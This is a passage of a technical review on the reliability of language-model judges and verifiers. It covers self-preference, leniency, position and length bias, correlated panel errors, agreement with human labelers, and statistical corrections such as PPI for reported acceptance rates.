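The results differ partly because the tasks do. The story selections contained no writing by the models, so judges had little to recognise until they saw a label. A judge might prefer a medical answer for its style, length or opinions without knowing who wrote it. The labels also differed. "Your own" is unambiguous, but a model may not know that it is GPT-5.6 Sol.

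Hiding names is therefore not enough to prevent self-preference, but a pipeline should still avoid telling the verifier that it wrote the answer, as happens when a model is asked to check its work in the same conversation. However, when Chae and colleagues repeated the test with research proposals, labelling proposals as the judge's own raised their overall scores but lowered their feasibility scores.

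### Self-preference in yes-or-no verdicts

Most of these studies asked for rankings or scores, while a verifier decides whether each claim passes. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested a task closer to verification, in which twelve models judged whether answers met criteria that a program could check. The criteria came from IFEval, which contains instructions such as "no commas", and LiveCodeBench, where each criterion was a test that the code had to pass.

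They looked only at criteria that an answer had failed and calculated

ratio = judge's false acceptance rate on its own answers / its average false acceptance rate on answers from other families

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. The table gives some of the results, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Judge | IFEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 (0.48–2.53) | 20.15 (16.57–24.58) |
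| gpt-oss-120b | 1.30 (0.81–1.85) | 5.97 (4.91–7.18) |
| Qwen3 235B | 1.30 (1.11–1.48) | 0.83 (0.62–1.07) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 (0.64–1.32) | 1.78 (1.58–1.99) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 (1.02–1.14) | 1.03 (0.97–1.08) |

On IFEval, the ratio was above 1 for eleven of the twelve judges, but significantly so for only two. GPT-5's ratio of 20 on LiveCodeBench is less serious than it seems, because 97% of its verdicts there were correct. It rarely accepted failing code from other models, so even a modest false acceptance rate on its own code produced a large ratio.

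GPT-5's failures might also have been harder to spot. When Pombal and colleagues compared only answers of similar difficulty for all the judges, GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in the three harder groups. The ratio for gpt-oss-120b fell to 1.13 in the hardest group, not significantly different from 1. Difficulty seems to explain more of the effect for some judges than for others.

An outside judge can help to measure this. Suppose two verifiers check the same unsupported claims and have these false acceptance rates:

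| Verifier | Claims by model A | Claims by other models |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30% | 20% |
| An outside model | 26% | 20% |

Model A accepts its own unsupported claims at a rate 10 percentage points higher than other unsupported claims. The outside model also accepts model A's unsupported claims at a higher rate, by 6 points, so only 4 points suggest a bias specific to model A. Even those 4 points could come from a misunderstanding that model A repeats when it checks its own work, rather than from a preference for its own text, though either would make the verdict equally unreliable.

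Judges showed less self-preference when they applied yes-or-no criteria than when they chose between two answers. A majority vote of judges from five model families reduced it further but did not eliminate it. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* reports that long reasoning before the verdict reduced harmful self-preference, but Pombal and colleagues found no benefit from more reasoning effort on IFEval.

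None of the 2026 studies asked judges whether a supplied context supports an answer. That task is more like checking a text for commas than ranking medical advice, so the modest IFEval ratios are probably the better guide. The risk is probably greater for borderline claims, where the verifier has to decide what a careful reader would infer.

### What a separate verifier adds

A verifier from another family doesn't have the same tendency to accept the answering model's text, and it may be right about things that the answering model got wrong. Lu and colleagues found that verifiers accepted more wrong answers when their own solutions resembled those of the answering model. Another model from the same family is less useful. In the medical study, models ranked answers from their own family 1.27 places higher than outside judges did, about the same gap as for their own answers alone.

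*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) suggests reserving one model family for evaluation and keeping it out of the systems under test. It also warns that the bias may persist because different families learn from much of the same text. For the same reason, two families can make the same mistakes.

A strong model's errors can still be hard for a separate verifier to find. In *Hard2Verify*, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to identify errors in the stronger models' answers. A verifier much weaker than the answering model may even do worse than self-checking. If neither model knows a fact, having the verifier check it from memory adds little, but a context that states the fact could settle the question.

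If only one model is available, it should check the answer in a new conversation that contains the context and the claim but not the reasoning behind the answer. Rewriting the answer as short, plain claims may also remove some of the style that encourages self-preference, although none of these studies tested that. If a separate verifier is available, the choice should depend on which checker accepts fewer of the answering model's unsupported claims at a similar rate of false rejections.

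## How consistent language models are when judging other models' answers

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng and colleagues asked people and GPT-4 which of two answers to a question was better. GPT-4 agreed with experts about as often as the experts agreed with each other. The use of language models as judges spread after this experiment, and later papers often cite the result as a reason to replace human graders.

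Choosing between two answers is a different task from deciding whether a context supports a claim. The better of two answers may still contain an invented date, and people may reasonably prefer it for its clarity or tone. A verifier is given only one claim and must judge it against a fixed standard.

A judge can do well at one task and badly at another. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges from nine providers, including leading models of April 2026, on MT-Bench and JudgeBench. MT-Bench, the 2023 test set, records which answer experts preferred, while JudgeBench records which answer is objectively correct. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth by kappa on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench.

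On MT-Bench, the judges matched the experts' choice in 79% to 85% of cases, but kappa was only 0.38 to 0.51. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, which they put at about one third. Chance can't explain all of it, because 85% agreement would then give a kappa of (0.85 − 0.33)/(1 − 0.33), or 0.78. Ties probably explain the rest. The percentages leave out pairs that people called a tie, while kappa apparently includes them, so the judges may have been bad at recognising when two answers were equally good.

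### Leniency

A verifier's most serious fault is leniency, which leads it to accept wrong answers. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models write feedback on 366 faulty programs by high-school students, then had the same models judge all the feedback. Experts labelled the feedback from six of the models. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid comments but rejected fewer than 25% of the invalid ones.

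Only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid, so a judge that accepted 96% of the valid comments and rejected 25% of the invalid ones would still be 91% accurate. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strictest judge, rejected 53.5% of the invalid comments but accepted only 83.8% of the valid ones.

*Judging the Judges* (2024) describes leniency with a simple statistical model. A judge gives the correct verdict with probability *P*c, and otherwise marks the answer "correct" with probability *P*₊. For Llama 2 70B, *P*c was estimated at 0.66 and *P*₊ at 0.99. A wrong answer would then pass with probability 0.34 × 0.99, or 34%, while a right answer would fail only 0.3% of the time. Most of the judges leaned towards acceptance, but JudgeLM-7B, with a *P*₊ of 0.19, leaned towards rejection. The statistical model doesn't explain why an unsure judge tends to accept.

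Checking feedback on code is harder than checking a claim against its context, because the judge has to work out what the program does and what the student intended. Hobbs and Hinson tested verifiers on claims with a context, and the verifiers missed only a fifth to a third of the unsupported claims. Skewed examples in the prompt can make a judge more lenient.

### Position and length

When a judge compares two answers, their order can decide the result. Norman and colleagues showed every pair in both orders, so an unbiased judge would choose the first answer half the time. They measured bias as how far the judge's actual rate was from one half. It ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, which chose the answer in the same position in 69% of its comparisons.

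The order of the answers seems to matter most when the judge can't tell which is better. Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, wrote 60 pairs of answers that met the same requirements in different words. Llama 3.1 8B chose the same position in both orders for 58 of them. When the two texts were identical, it correctly declared a tie all 40 times. Order also mattered more on harder questions in the larger study, where swapping the answers changed a median of 9% of verdicts on MT-Bench and 17% on the harder JudgeBench. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were exceptions, as they were more consistent on JudgeBench.

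*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, July 2026) examines whether better judges are less biased by comparing four sizes of Qwen3 and four releases of MiniMax's M2 model. On LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs of answers designed to mislead judges, swapping the answers changed 32% of verdicts for the smallest Qwen3 and 12% to 15% for the MiniMax models. Order affected every judge, but it affected the more accurate ones less.

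A verifier that reads one claim has no second answer to swap it with, so most of this evidence doesn't apply to it. The order of the labels in its prompt could still matter. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) reversed the order of the labels on entailment items, and the accuracy of a nine-judge majority vote changed only from 72.0% to 72.9%. Position effects might return if a prompt lists many claims to be judged together, which is a reason to check claims separately.

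Studies disagree on how much an answer's length biases a judge, which may mistake a long answer for a thorough one. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between the difference in length and the verdict, with values below 0.011 for all 21 judges. Yang and colleagues added a harmless, uninformative string to answers and measured a length bias of 0.547 for the smallest Qwen3 and about 0.13 for the MiniMax models. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) reports a length bias rate of 30.5% for o4-mini, well above that model's average of 12.3% over all the biases tested.

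The different methods may explain the disagreement. Norman and colleagues used existing answers, which varied in both length and quality, so effects in opposite directions could cancel out in the correlation. Padding changes an answer's length but not its useful content, so it is a better test of whether length can sway a judge. Length is more likely to sway a verifier that judges a whole answer at once than one that checks short claims, which leave little room for padding. Extra sentences also give the whole-answer verifier more details to miss.

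### Rewording and layout

A language model judging an answer should give the same verdict if the answer is paraphrased or has a few extra blank lines. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes software for testing this, which RAND, an American research organisation, published in March 2026. A language model rewrites answers in ways that should either preserve or reverse the verdict, and a person can review the changes. The software then counts how often the judge gives the expected verdict.

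Dev and colleagues tried it on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick, with ten answers from each of three benchmarks. For PERSUADE, the judge grades a school essay from 1 to 6. For HarmBench and FORTRESS, it mostly gives a yes-or-no verdict on whether an answer is harmful. The table shows the share of verdicts that were as expected, averaged over the four judges.

| Change to the answer | PERSUADE | HarmBench | FORTRESS |
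|---|---|---|---|
| None, same input repeated | 37.5% | 68.2% | 83.3% |
| Layout, average of three tests | 42.5% | 55.6% | 78.3% |
| Paraphrase | 60.0% | 71.7% | 57.5% |
| Longer version | 42.5% | 76.7% | 65.0% |
| Rewritten to reverse the verdict | not tested | 63.3% | 50.0% |

Dev and colleagues conclude that layout changes reduce judges' accuracy more than paraphrases do. The first row weakens this conclusion, because on PERSUADE the judges gave the expected grade only 37.5% of the time even on unchanged essays, so the low layout scores there aren't evidence of a layout effect. The effect on HarmBench may be real, but with ten answers and a true rate of 60%, the standard error for one judge is 15 percentage points. On FORTRESS, paraphrasing reduced accuracy more than layout changes did.

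The last row is more worrying for a verifier, because on FORTRESS the judges gave the right verdict for only half of the answers that the software had rewritten to reverse the correct verdict. Missing such a rewrite is similar to missing a changed date in a claim. In a separate test, the judges checked 16 records of AI agents at work, each altered to contain a violation. Claude Opus 4.5 caught 11 of the violations, and the other three judges caught 14 each.

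A verifier's input includes paraphrases whenever a splitter rewrites part of an answer as a claim, and odd layouts whenever the context comes from a web page. Godbole and Jia found a reliance on shared wording, which could make a paraphrase change the verdict. Comparing the verdicts on the original and reworded claims directly would test this better than comparing each verdict with an expected label.

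Rewording a judge's instructions can affect its verdict as much as rewording the answer. Usami and colleagues gave judges 102 pairs in which one answer was better, and counted a tie as a miss. Qwen2.5-32B chose the better answer 82% of the time with a neutral prompt and 59% with a strict one. In a separate test, it never preferred one of two identical answers with either prompt, so a judge can pass that test and still miss many real differences.

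### Different verdicts on the same input

A language model normally picks each word with some randomness, so a model judging a borderline claim can pass it on one run and fail it on the next. Setting the temperature, which controls the randomness, to 0 removes most of this variation. Norman and colleagues cite earlier research in which judges repeated over 95% of their verdicts at temperature 0 but as few as 70% at temperature 1.

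In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, Biskupski and Kleber (2026) tested repeatability with yes-or-no verdicts, which are closer to a verifier's task. They began with 37 models and five prompts, and dropped those that wrote unreadable replies, made too many mistakes or ran too slowly. The remaining 12 models, each with three prompts, judged 534 labelled items five times at temperature 0. Agreement between runs was at least 95.5% for every combination of model and prompt, and GPT-4o had the highest F1 score, 0.96.

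These are good results, but most of the items test whether an answer is harmful, reveals personal information or damages a brand, and only 68 test whether it is correct according to a reference. A single annotator wrote the labels, so nobody knows how many items were borderline. Judgments of claims that depend on a word like "still" in the Marlow context are probably less repeatable.

Small inconsistencies compound in a long answer, just as false rejections do. If a verifier repeats 95.5% of its verdicts and the changes are independent, there is a 60% chance that at least one of 20 verdicts will differ between two runs. Under the strict rule, the same answer could easily pass one run and fail the next.

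A judge can give the same wrong verdict every time. In the study by Norman and colleagues, Qwen 3 8B had a test-retest reliability of 0.992, among the highest of any judge, but it also had the strongest position bias, and its kappa on JudgeBench was only 0.29. Asking a judge to review its verdict doesn't fix this either. When Biskupski and Kleber gave six models their own verdicts and reasoning to correct, accuracy fell for nearly every combination of model and prompt.

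### Why a panel of judges adds so little

Several judges can vote on each claim, in the hope that they will outvote one another's mistakes. This works only if they make different mistakes. Suppose judge A is wrong on 20 of 100 claims, and judges B and C are each wrong on 26. Their errors overlap like this:

| Judges that are wrong | Claims | Majority verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 12 | wrong |
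| B and C | 6 | wrong |
| A only | 8 | right |
| B only | 8 | right |
| C only | 8 | right |
| None | 58 | right |

The majority is wrong on 18 claims, only two fewer than judge A alone. B and C correct eight of A's mistakes, but they also outvote A on six claims that A had judged correctly. If the three judges made mistakes at the same rates but independently, the majority would be wrong on only 14 or 15 claims.

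Kohli uses a formula from survey sampling to express how many independent votes a panel is worth:

*n*eff = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

Here *k* is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. φ is 0 if errors are independent and 1 if the judges always fail on the same claims. In the example above, φ is about 0.45. Kohli measured 0.39 for nine models from seven families on MNLI items. At that value, three judges count as 3/(1 + 2 × 0.39), or 1.7 independent votes, and nine count as 2.2. Adding more judges can't raise the total above 1/0.39, about 2.6.

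Kohli used 1,000 items from each of three datasets, with 100 human labels per item. On MNLI, a panel of nine judges, deciding by majority vote, was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. On SNLI, the panel scored 77.7%, well below the best judge's 84.2%. Picking the best judge and finding out whether a panel is worth using both require labelled data. Even when all nine judges agreed on an MNLI item, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

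Some of these errors are debatable, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. If all nine models gave the same defensible minority reading, they would all count as wrong. However, on the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people chose the same label, the panel was still worth only 2.7 votes. About half of the errors that all nine judges shared came from overusing "contradiction". Where the human label was neutral, this mistake would not affect a verifier with two labels, which would treat both neutral and contradiction as unsupported.

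Using judges from different model families made their errors only slightly less correlated. The average correlation was 0.44 between two OpenAI or two Meta models and 0.39 between models from different families. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A judge from another family may still reduce self-preference, but it will often make the same mistakes as the answering model. Having the judges reason before giving a verdict raised the average correlation to 0.46.

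Sampling one judge several times is even less useful. On LLMBar, Yang and colleagues found correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between repeated verdicts by Qwen3 models, and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. Across all the repeated-vote panels on LLMBar, a prediction of accuracy that assumed independent errors was off by a median of 7.8 percentage points, while one that allowed for correlation was off by 0.8.

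Letting a minority of judges reject an answer can make a panel stricter. In the study of programming feedback, a majority vote of the 14 judges rejected only 19.2% of the invalid comments. When four votes were enough to reject a comment, the panel rejected 30.9% of the invalid comments and still accepted 95.5% of the valid ones. Jain and colleagues chose the number four using labelled comments, so it may not suit another task. The rule also can't catch errors that nearly every judge misses.

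### How the context changes shared errors

Giving judges a context can remove many of the errors they share. In *JuryProbe*, Zhou and Lin (2026) took true claims from FEVER and changed a number or a name to make them false. Three small models judged the claims first from memory and then with a trustworthy reference text.

When judging from memory, all three judges accepted 15.9% of the claims with a false number, about three times the share that independent errors would produce. That share counts only false claims that GPT-4o could detect. When given the reference, they never all accepted the same false claim. On 190 false scientific claims from SciFact, the number that all three accepted fell from 10 to zero. Their errors on these claims were still somewhat correlated (0.11) when they read the full abstract.

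This seems to conflict with Kohli's results, since those judges were also given a text. The claims probably explain the difference. Zhou and Lin used references that directly contradicted the false claims, so a judge could reject them after one comparison, while many of Kohli's items were open to interpretation. Neither experiment tested plausible claims about things the context doesn't mention, which matter most for a verifier. A whole panel could easily accept such a claim, because all its members may have learned the missing fact in training.

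The context also has to contain the evidence. When a simple keyword search supplied sentences for the SciFact claims, the panel and search together accepted only about 2% of false claims, but the share of true claims accepted fell from 59.5% with no reference to 32.6% with three retrieved sentences. Claims in that test first had to pass a vote from memory, so a verifier that used only the retrieved text might accept a different share.

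### Agreement with people about support

Three studies from late 2026 compared model judges with people on tasks similar to a verifier's. *Unjamming Deferrals* (Farinas, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) tested a campus assistant that answers students' questions about postponing exams. Three people and GPT-5.4 scored how well the policy documents supported each answer, from 0 to 2. *SIMXAI* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested an assistant that explains the output of other software. Llama 3.1 8B judged whether the assistant's responses were faithful to that output. For *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), two annotators and DeepSeek's V4 Flash judged whether word-for-word quotations supported medical claims fully, partly or not at all.

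| Study | Items | Same verdict from judge and people | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farinas and colleagues | 39 answers | 72% | 0.40 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 71 responses | about 90% | not reported |
| *Verifiable by Construction* | 70 claims with quotations | 89–91% | 0.81–0.86 |

In the campus study, the average scores were almost identical, 1.63 from the human raters and 1.67 from the judge, GPT-5.4. But the judge and the raters gave different scores to 11 of the 39 answers. Errors in opposite directions cancelled out in the average, as they did in the acceptance rates that Ahmad and colleagues measured. The raters agreed closely with each other (average pairwise kappa 0.87), so an unclear task is unlikely to explain all of their disagreement with the judge.

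A judge that approved every response would have agreed with people slightly more often than the judge in the study by Nguyen and colleagues, which agreed with them 90% of the time, because people found between 91.5% and 93.6% of the responses faithful. Suppose the judge and the people each approved 92% of the responses. They would agree by chance on 0.92² + 0.08², or 85.3%, of them. Agreement of 90% would then give a kappa of (0.90 − 0.853)/(1 − 0.853), or about 0.32. The 90% figure could therefore reflect even weaker agreement than the campus study's kappa of 0.40.

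About the same percentage agreement gives a much higher kappa on the medical claims because the verdicts were more varied, which made chance agreement much lower. The sample contained 30 claims the judge had called fully supported, 30 partly supported and 10 unsupported. The judge agreed with the annotators about as well as they agreed with each other. Checking a claim against a short quotation is probably also easier than checking a whole answer against several policy documents.

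The medical study also suggests that judges are not always lenient. The judge differed from the first annotator on six claims and from the second on eight, and it was stricter every time. In the campus study, GPT-5.4 was noticeably more generous than people only when scoring correctness, with an average of 1.44 compared with their 1.24. Kappa for correctness was 0.14. On a second version of the assistant, which ran a higher-precision copy of the same model, kappa for correctness rose to 0.46, while kappa for support stayed almost the same at 0.39. Both samples are small, but they suggest that a judge may be less lenient when it only has to compare an answer with a text.

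## Testing a verifier and correcting the rates it reports

A verifier's error rates depend on the documents, the answering model and the prompt, so published scores are a poor guide to its performance in a particular system. Anyone who relies on a verifier should have people label a sample of the system's own answers and compare those labels with the verifier's verdicts. The labels can also correct the verifier's figures, such as the share of answers it accepts, which usually differs from the share that the contexts support.

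### Building a validation set

A validation set is a collection of labelled answers used only to measure the verifier's errors. It should contain real answers from the system, drawn at random, each with the context the system used. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, calls random sampling "not optional", because later corrections depend on it. A set built from user complaints would probably contain mostly blatant errors, which would make the verifier look better at catching errors than it is.

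Two people should label each answer separately, without seeing the verifier's verdict or reasoning. They can then discuss their disagreements or ask a third person to decide. Their original labels are worth keeping because the level of agreement shows how clear the standard of support is. Arawjo recommends combining human labels with a judge's verdicts only where people would reach "substantial agreement", conventionally a kappa above 0.6. If agreement is lower, the standard probably needs rewriting. Some claims will stay ambiguous, as many did when Seo and colleagues reviewed existing datasets. Deleting these claims would make the verifier look more accurate than it is in use.

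The validation answers should not appear among the prompt's examples or guide changes to the prompt. Arawjo counts even informal adjustments as cheating. If someone reads the verifier's mistakes and rewords the prompt to fix them, the measured error rates will be too low.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives similar advice for AI evaluations in general. It suggests using a handful of items for exploration, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final result, but adds that absolute numbers matter more than these percentages. For a verifier, the final set should often be larger than the tuning set, because measuring a rare error takes many labels.

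### When unsupported answers are rare

Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers, of which 50 are unsupported. Its verifier accepts 95% of the supported answers and rejects 70% of the unsupported ones. In round numbers, the result is:

| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context supports the answer | 902 | 48 | 950 |
| Context does not support it | 15 | 35 | 50 |
| Total | 917 | 83 | 1,000 |

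The verifier's accuracy is about 94%, lower than the 95% it would get by accepting every answer. It flags 83 answers, but only 35 of them (42%) are unsupported, and it accepts 15 unsupported answers. It is still useful because the share of unsupported answers falls from 5% among all answers to 1.6% among those it accepts.

The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on how common unsupported answers are. With the same verifier error rates and 200 unsupported answers in 1,000, 78% of the flags would be correct. In a test set where half the answers are unsupported, 93% would be. Most flags could therefore be false alarms in a system that seldom gives unsupported answers, even if the verifier almost never raises one on a balanced benchmark.

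Rare errors are also hard to measure. A random sample of 200 answers from this system would contain only about ten unsupported ones. If the verifier accepted three of the ten, its measured false acceptance rate would be 30%, with a 95% interval from 11% to 60%. If it accepted 30 of 100 unsupported answers, the interval would be 22% to 40%. Arawjo's general minimum of 30 labels per condition is far too low to measure this rate.

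Labeling a larger share of the rejected answers can find more errors, because errors are concentrated there. Suppose people label all 83 rejected answers and 200 of the 917 accepted ones, and find 35 unsupported answers in the first group and three in the second. Scaled up to all 917 accepted answers, those three become about 14, so the false acceptance rate is 14/(35 + 14), or 29%. Without scaling, the calculation would give 3/38, or 8%.

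An overall rate can also hide a weakness on one kind of answer. One judge that Usami and colleagues tested met their overall standard on 485 pairs of answers. But with the stricter of two prompts, it chose the better answer in only 58 of the 154 pairs about following precise instructions. It makes sense to report a verifier's results on dates, numbers and multi-step claims separately if there are enough of each.

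### Correcting the acceptance rate

Let Se be the share of supported answers that the verifier accepts, Sp the share of unsupported answers that it rejects, and *t* the true share of supported answers. The verifier accepts some answers correctly and some wrongly, so

observed acceptance rate = Se × *t* + (1 − Sp) × (1 − *t*)

Solving for *t* gives

*t* = (observed + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

If the verifier's sensitivity (Se) is 0.95, its specificity (Sp) is 0.70 and it accepts 82% of answers, the true rate is (0.82 + 0.70 − 1)/(0.95 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.52/0.65, or 80%. Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues recommend it for language model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025).

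With these error rates, the raw acceptance rate overstates the share of supported answers when that share is below about 86% and understates it when the share is higher. In the example with 50 unsupported answers in 1,000, the verifier accepts 92% of answers although 95% are supported. If a system's share of supported answers rose from 80% to 95%, its acceptance rate would rise only from 82% to 92%.

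People have to estimate Se and Sp from labelled answers, and this adds uncertainty. If *a* is the observed acceptance rate among *n* answers, and people have labelled *m*₁ supported and *m*₀ unsupported answers, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[*a*(1 − *a*)/*n* + (1 − *t*)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/*m*₀ + *t*² × Se(1 − Se)/*m*₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

Suppose the verifier accepts 82% of 1,000 answers, and people label another 200 and find that 160 are supported. The corrected rate is then 80%, with a 95% interval of about 7.1 percentage points either way. Running the verifier on a million more answers would only reduce this to 6.0, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the 200 labels. The interval also depends on the denominator, Se + Sp − 1, which is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one that guesses, so a weak verifier makes the interval very wide.

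In simulations by Lee and colleagues, with 1,000 judged answers and 200 labels, the usual interval around the raw rate almost never contained the true rate, except at a few values. The corrected interval contained it about 95% of the time. (Their published version also adjusts the counts slightly to work better in small samples.)

The correction isn't always worth making. Having people label 200 random answers, without using the verifier, would also give an estimate of 80%, with a margin of only 5.5 points. Lee and colleagues worked out when the corrected rate is more precise than human labels alone, assuming that the verifier can judge an unlimited number of answers. By their formula, a verifier with equal Se and Sp needs at least 85% on both when half the answers are supported, 89% when 80% are supported and 96% when 95% are. None of the seven judges they tested on people's preferences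 between chatbots, including Claude Opus 4.6, was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another preference benchmark.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) makes better use of the same labels. It measures how far the verifier's acceptance rate differs from the human rate on the labelled answers and subtracts the difference from its rate on the rest:

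PPI estimate = acceptance rate on unlabelled answers − (acceptance rate on labelled answers − human rate on labelled answers)

In the example, people find 160 of the 200 labelled answers (80%) supported, and the verifier accepts 164 (82%). The verifier's rate is therefore 2 points too high, so if it accepts 84% of the unlabelled answers, the corrected estimate is that 82% are supported.

A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human rate and adds only part of the difference between the verifier's two rates:

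PPI++ estimate = human rate + λ × (acceptance rate on unlabelled answers − acceptance rate on labelled answers)

If the verifier is useless, the weight λ is close to 0 and the estimate relies on the human labels. In the example, the best weight is about 0.59, so the estimate is 80% + 0.59 × 2 points, or 81.2%.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that in large samples PPI has a smaller variance than the error-rate correction, provided that the labelled answers are a random sample of the same population. Their formulas give these margins if the verifier accepts 82% of both groups:

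| Method | Estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's raw acceptance rate | 82% | ±2.4 points |
| 200 human labels alone | 80% | ±5.5 points |
| Error-rate correction | 80% | ±7.1 points |
| PPI | 80% | ±5.0 points |
| PPI++ | 80% | ±4.4 points |

The raw rate has the narrowest margin of error, but it is centered on the wrong number. With 10,000 answers, the margin would shrink to 0.8 points and the interval would exclude the true rate.

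The gain from PPI++ depends on ρ, the correlation between the human labels and the verifier's verdicts. If people label *m* of *N* answers, the result is about as precise as this number of human labels:

effective labels = *m* / (1 − ρ²(1 − *m*/*N*))

Here ρ² is 0.46, so labeling 200 of the 1,200 answers and using the verifier on the rest gives about as precise an estimate as 323 labels alone. If only 5% of answers were unsupported, the same verifier would have a ρ² of 0.27, and the equivalent number of labels would fall to 257. Arawjo suggests aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4 and not using the judge below 0.2.

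### When the error rates shift

The two corrections fail in different circumstances. Suppose the labelled answers come from a month when 80% of answers were supported, and the share then drops to 50% while Se and Sp stay the same. The verifier now accepts 62.5%. The error-rate correction gives the correct 50%, but PPI still subtracts 2 points and gives 60.5%. Lee and colleagues prefer the error-rate correction for this reason.

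The error-rate correction gives wrong results if Se or Sp changes, and either can easily change when the answers come from a different model. Suppose 80% of the answers from both model A and model B are supported, but B's errors are subtler. The verifier accepts 95% of supported answers from either model, but it rejects 70% of A's unsupported answers and only 50% of B's. It therefore accepts 82% of A's answers and 86% of B's. Correcting both with the rates measured on A gives 80% for A and 86.2% for B, which widens the false gap between them from 4 points to about 6.

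*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a worse case in real data. Mistral Large judged answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to exam-style questions from MMLU-Pro. The table shows Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

| Method | Biology | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +0.3 |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
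| Error-rate correction, shared rates | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Error-rate correction, separate rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |

In biology, the shared correction put the wrong model ahead by 33 points with high confidence. The judge was hardly better than guessing on Gemma's answers, where Se + Sp − 1 was 0.09, compared with 0.38 on Qwen's. PPI++ put the right model ahead, but its interval did not contain the true difference.

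Fiedler recommends reporting Se + Sp − 1 for each model, and the difference between models, with intervals. A clear difference rules out using the same rates for both models. In the mathematics results, the interval for the difference included zero but the shared correction was still wrong, so sharing rates can be unsafe even without a clear difference. Labeling each model's answers separately takes more work but is sounder for comparing models.

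Error rates can also shift between subjects. Arawjo used 860 student essays on four topics, and trained raters had scored the topics about equally (p = 0.47). On a labelled sample, the average score from six language models agreed with the raters' scores with a kappa of 0.66. But the models scored one topic too generously, and their scores differed significantly between topics on a standard test (p = 0.0002). After correction with PPI, using 30 labelled essays per topic, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.31).

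Yes-or-no verdicts carry the same risk. In one of Arawjo's simulations, a test using a judge with a kappa of 0.81 produced false findings about 37% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. The correction is therefore needed even when the agreement score is good.

A published figure should come with enough detail for a reader to check it. For the running example, the report could say: "The verifier accepted 82% of 1,000 answers. After correction with PPI++, using 200 randomly sampled answers with human labels, we estimate that 80% are supported (95% interval 76% to 84%)." It should also give Se and Sp with their intervals, the agreement between the human raters, the verifier's exact model version and prompt, and whether the labeled answers came from the same answering model.

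### Can the verifier replace an annotator?

The corrections above still need human labelers. The AltRA-Test checks whether a model could replace one of them. Omar and colleagues published it in November 2026 and used it in the prompt comparison described earlier. The test requires at least three human labels per item, but unlike an earlier version called the Alt-Test, it doesn't require the same people to label every item.

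The test works as follows:

1. A program draws a random sample of the items, allowing repeats, and picks three human labels for each.
2. It makes a second set of labels by replacing one of the three with the model's label.
3. It calculates the agreement within each set, using Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa.
4. It repeats this several hundred times and checks whether the loss of agreement stays within an allowed margin in at least 95% of the samples.

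With panels of three, the margin is

allowed loss = 0.1 × (1 − human agreement)

If human agreement is 0.6, the mixed panels may lose up to 0.04. If it is 0.9, they may lose only 0.01.

In simulations with 100 items, the test passed 88% of models that were more accurate than the simulated people and fewer than 5% of those that were less accurate. On 20 real datasets, 71 of 201 pairs of model and dataset passed with the default prompt. With the best prompt for each pair, 95 passed, but choosing the best of up to five prompts on the same items inflates that figure.

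The dataset closest to a verifier's task was ChaosNLI, a set of entailment items with many human labels. Human agreement was only 0.28, and replacing a human labeler with a model kept agreement at least that high for eight of the 11 models. This is only modest evidence for the models, because it is easy to match people who often disagree. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2, since even random labels began to pass when it fell below 0.1.

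A verifier may need more than the 100 items that Omar and colleagues found were often enough, because they report that tasks with only two labels need more. Also, if 5% of answers are unsupported, a sample of 100 contains only about five of them. Passing the test doesn't show that the verifier could replace all the annotators, or that its false acceptance rate is low enough for a particular use.

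### What an error costs in each use

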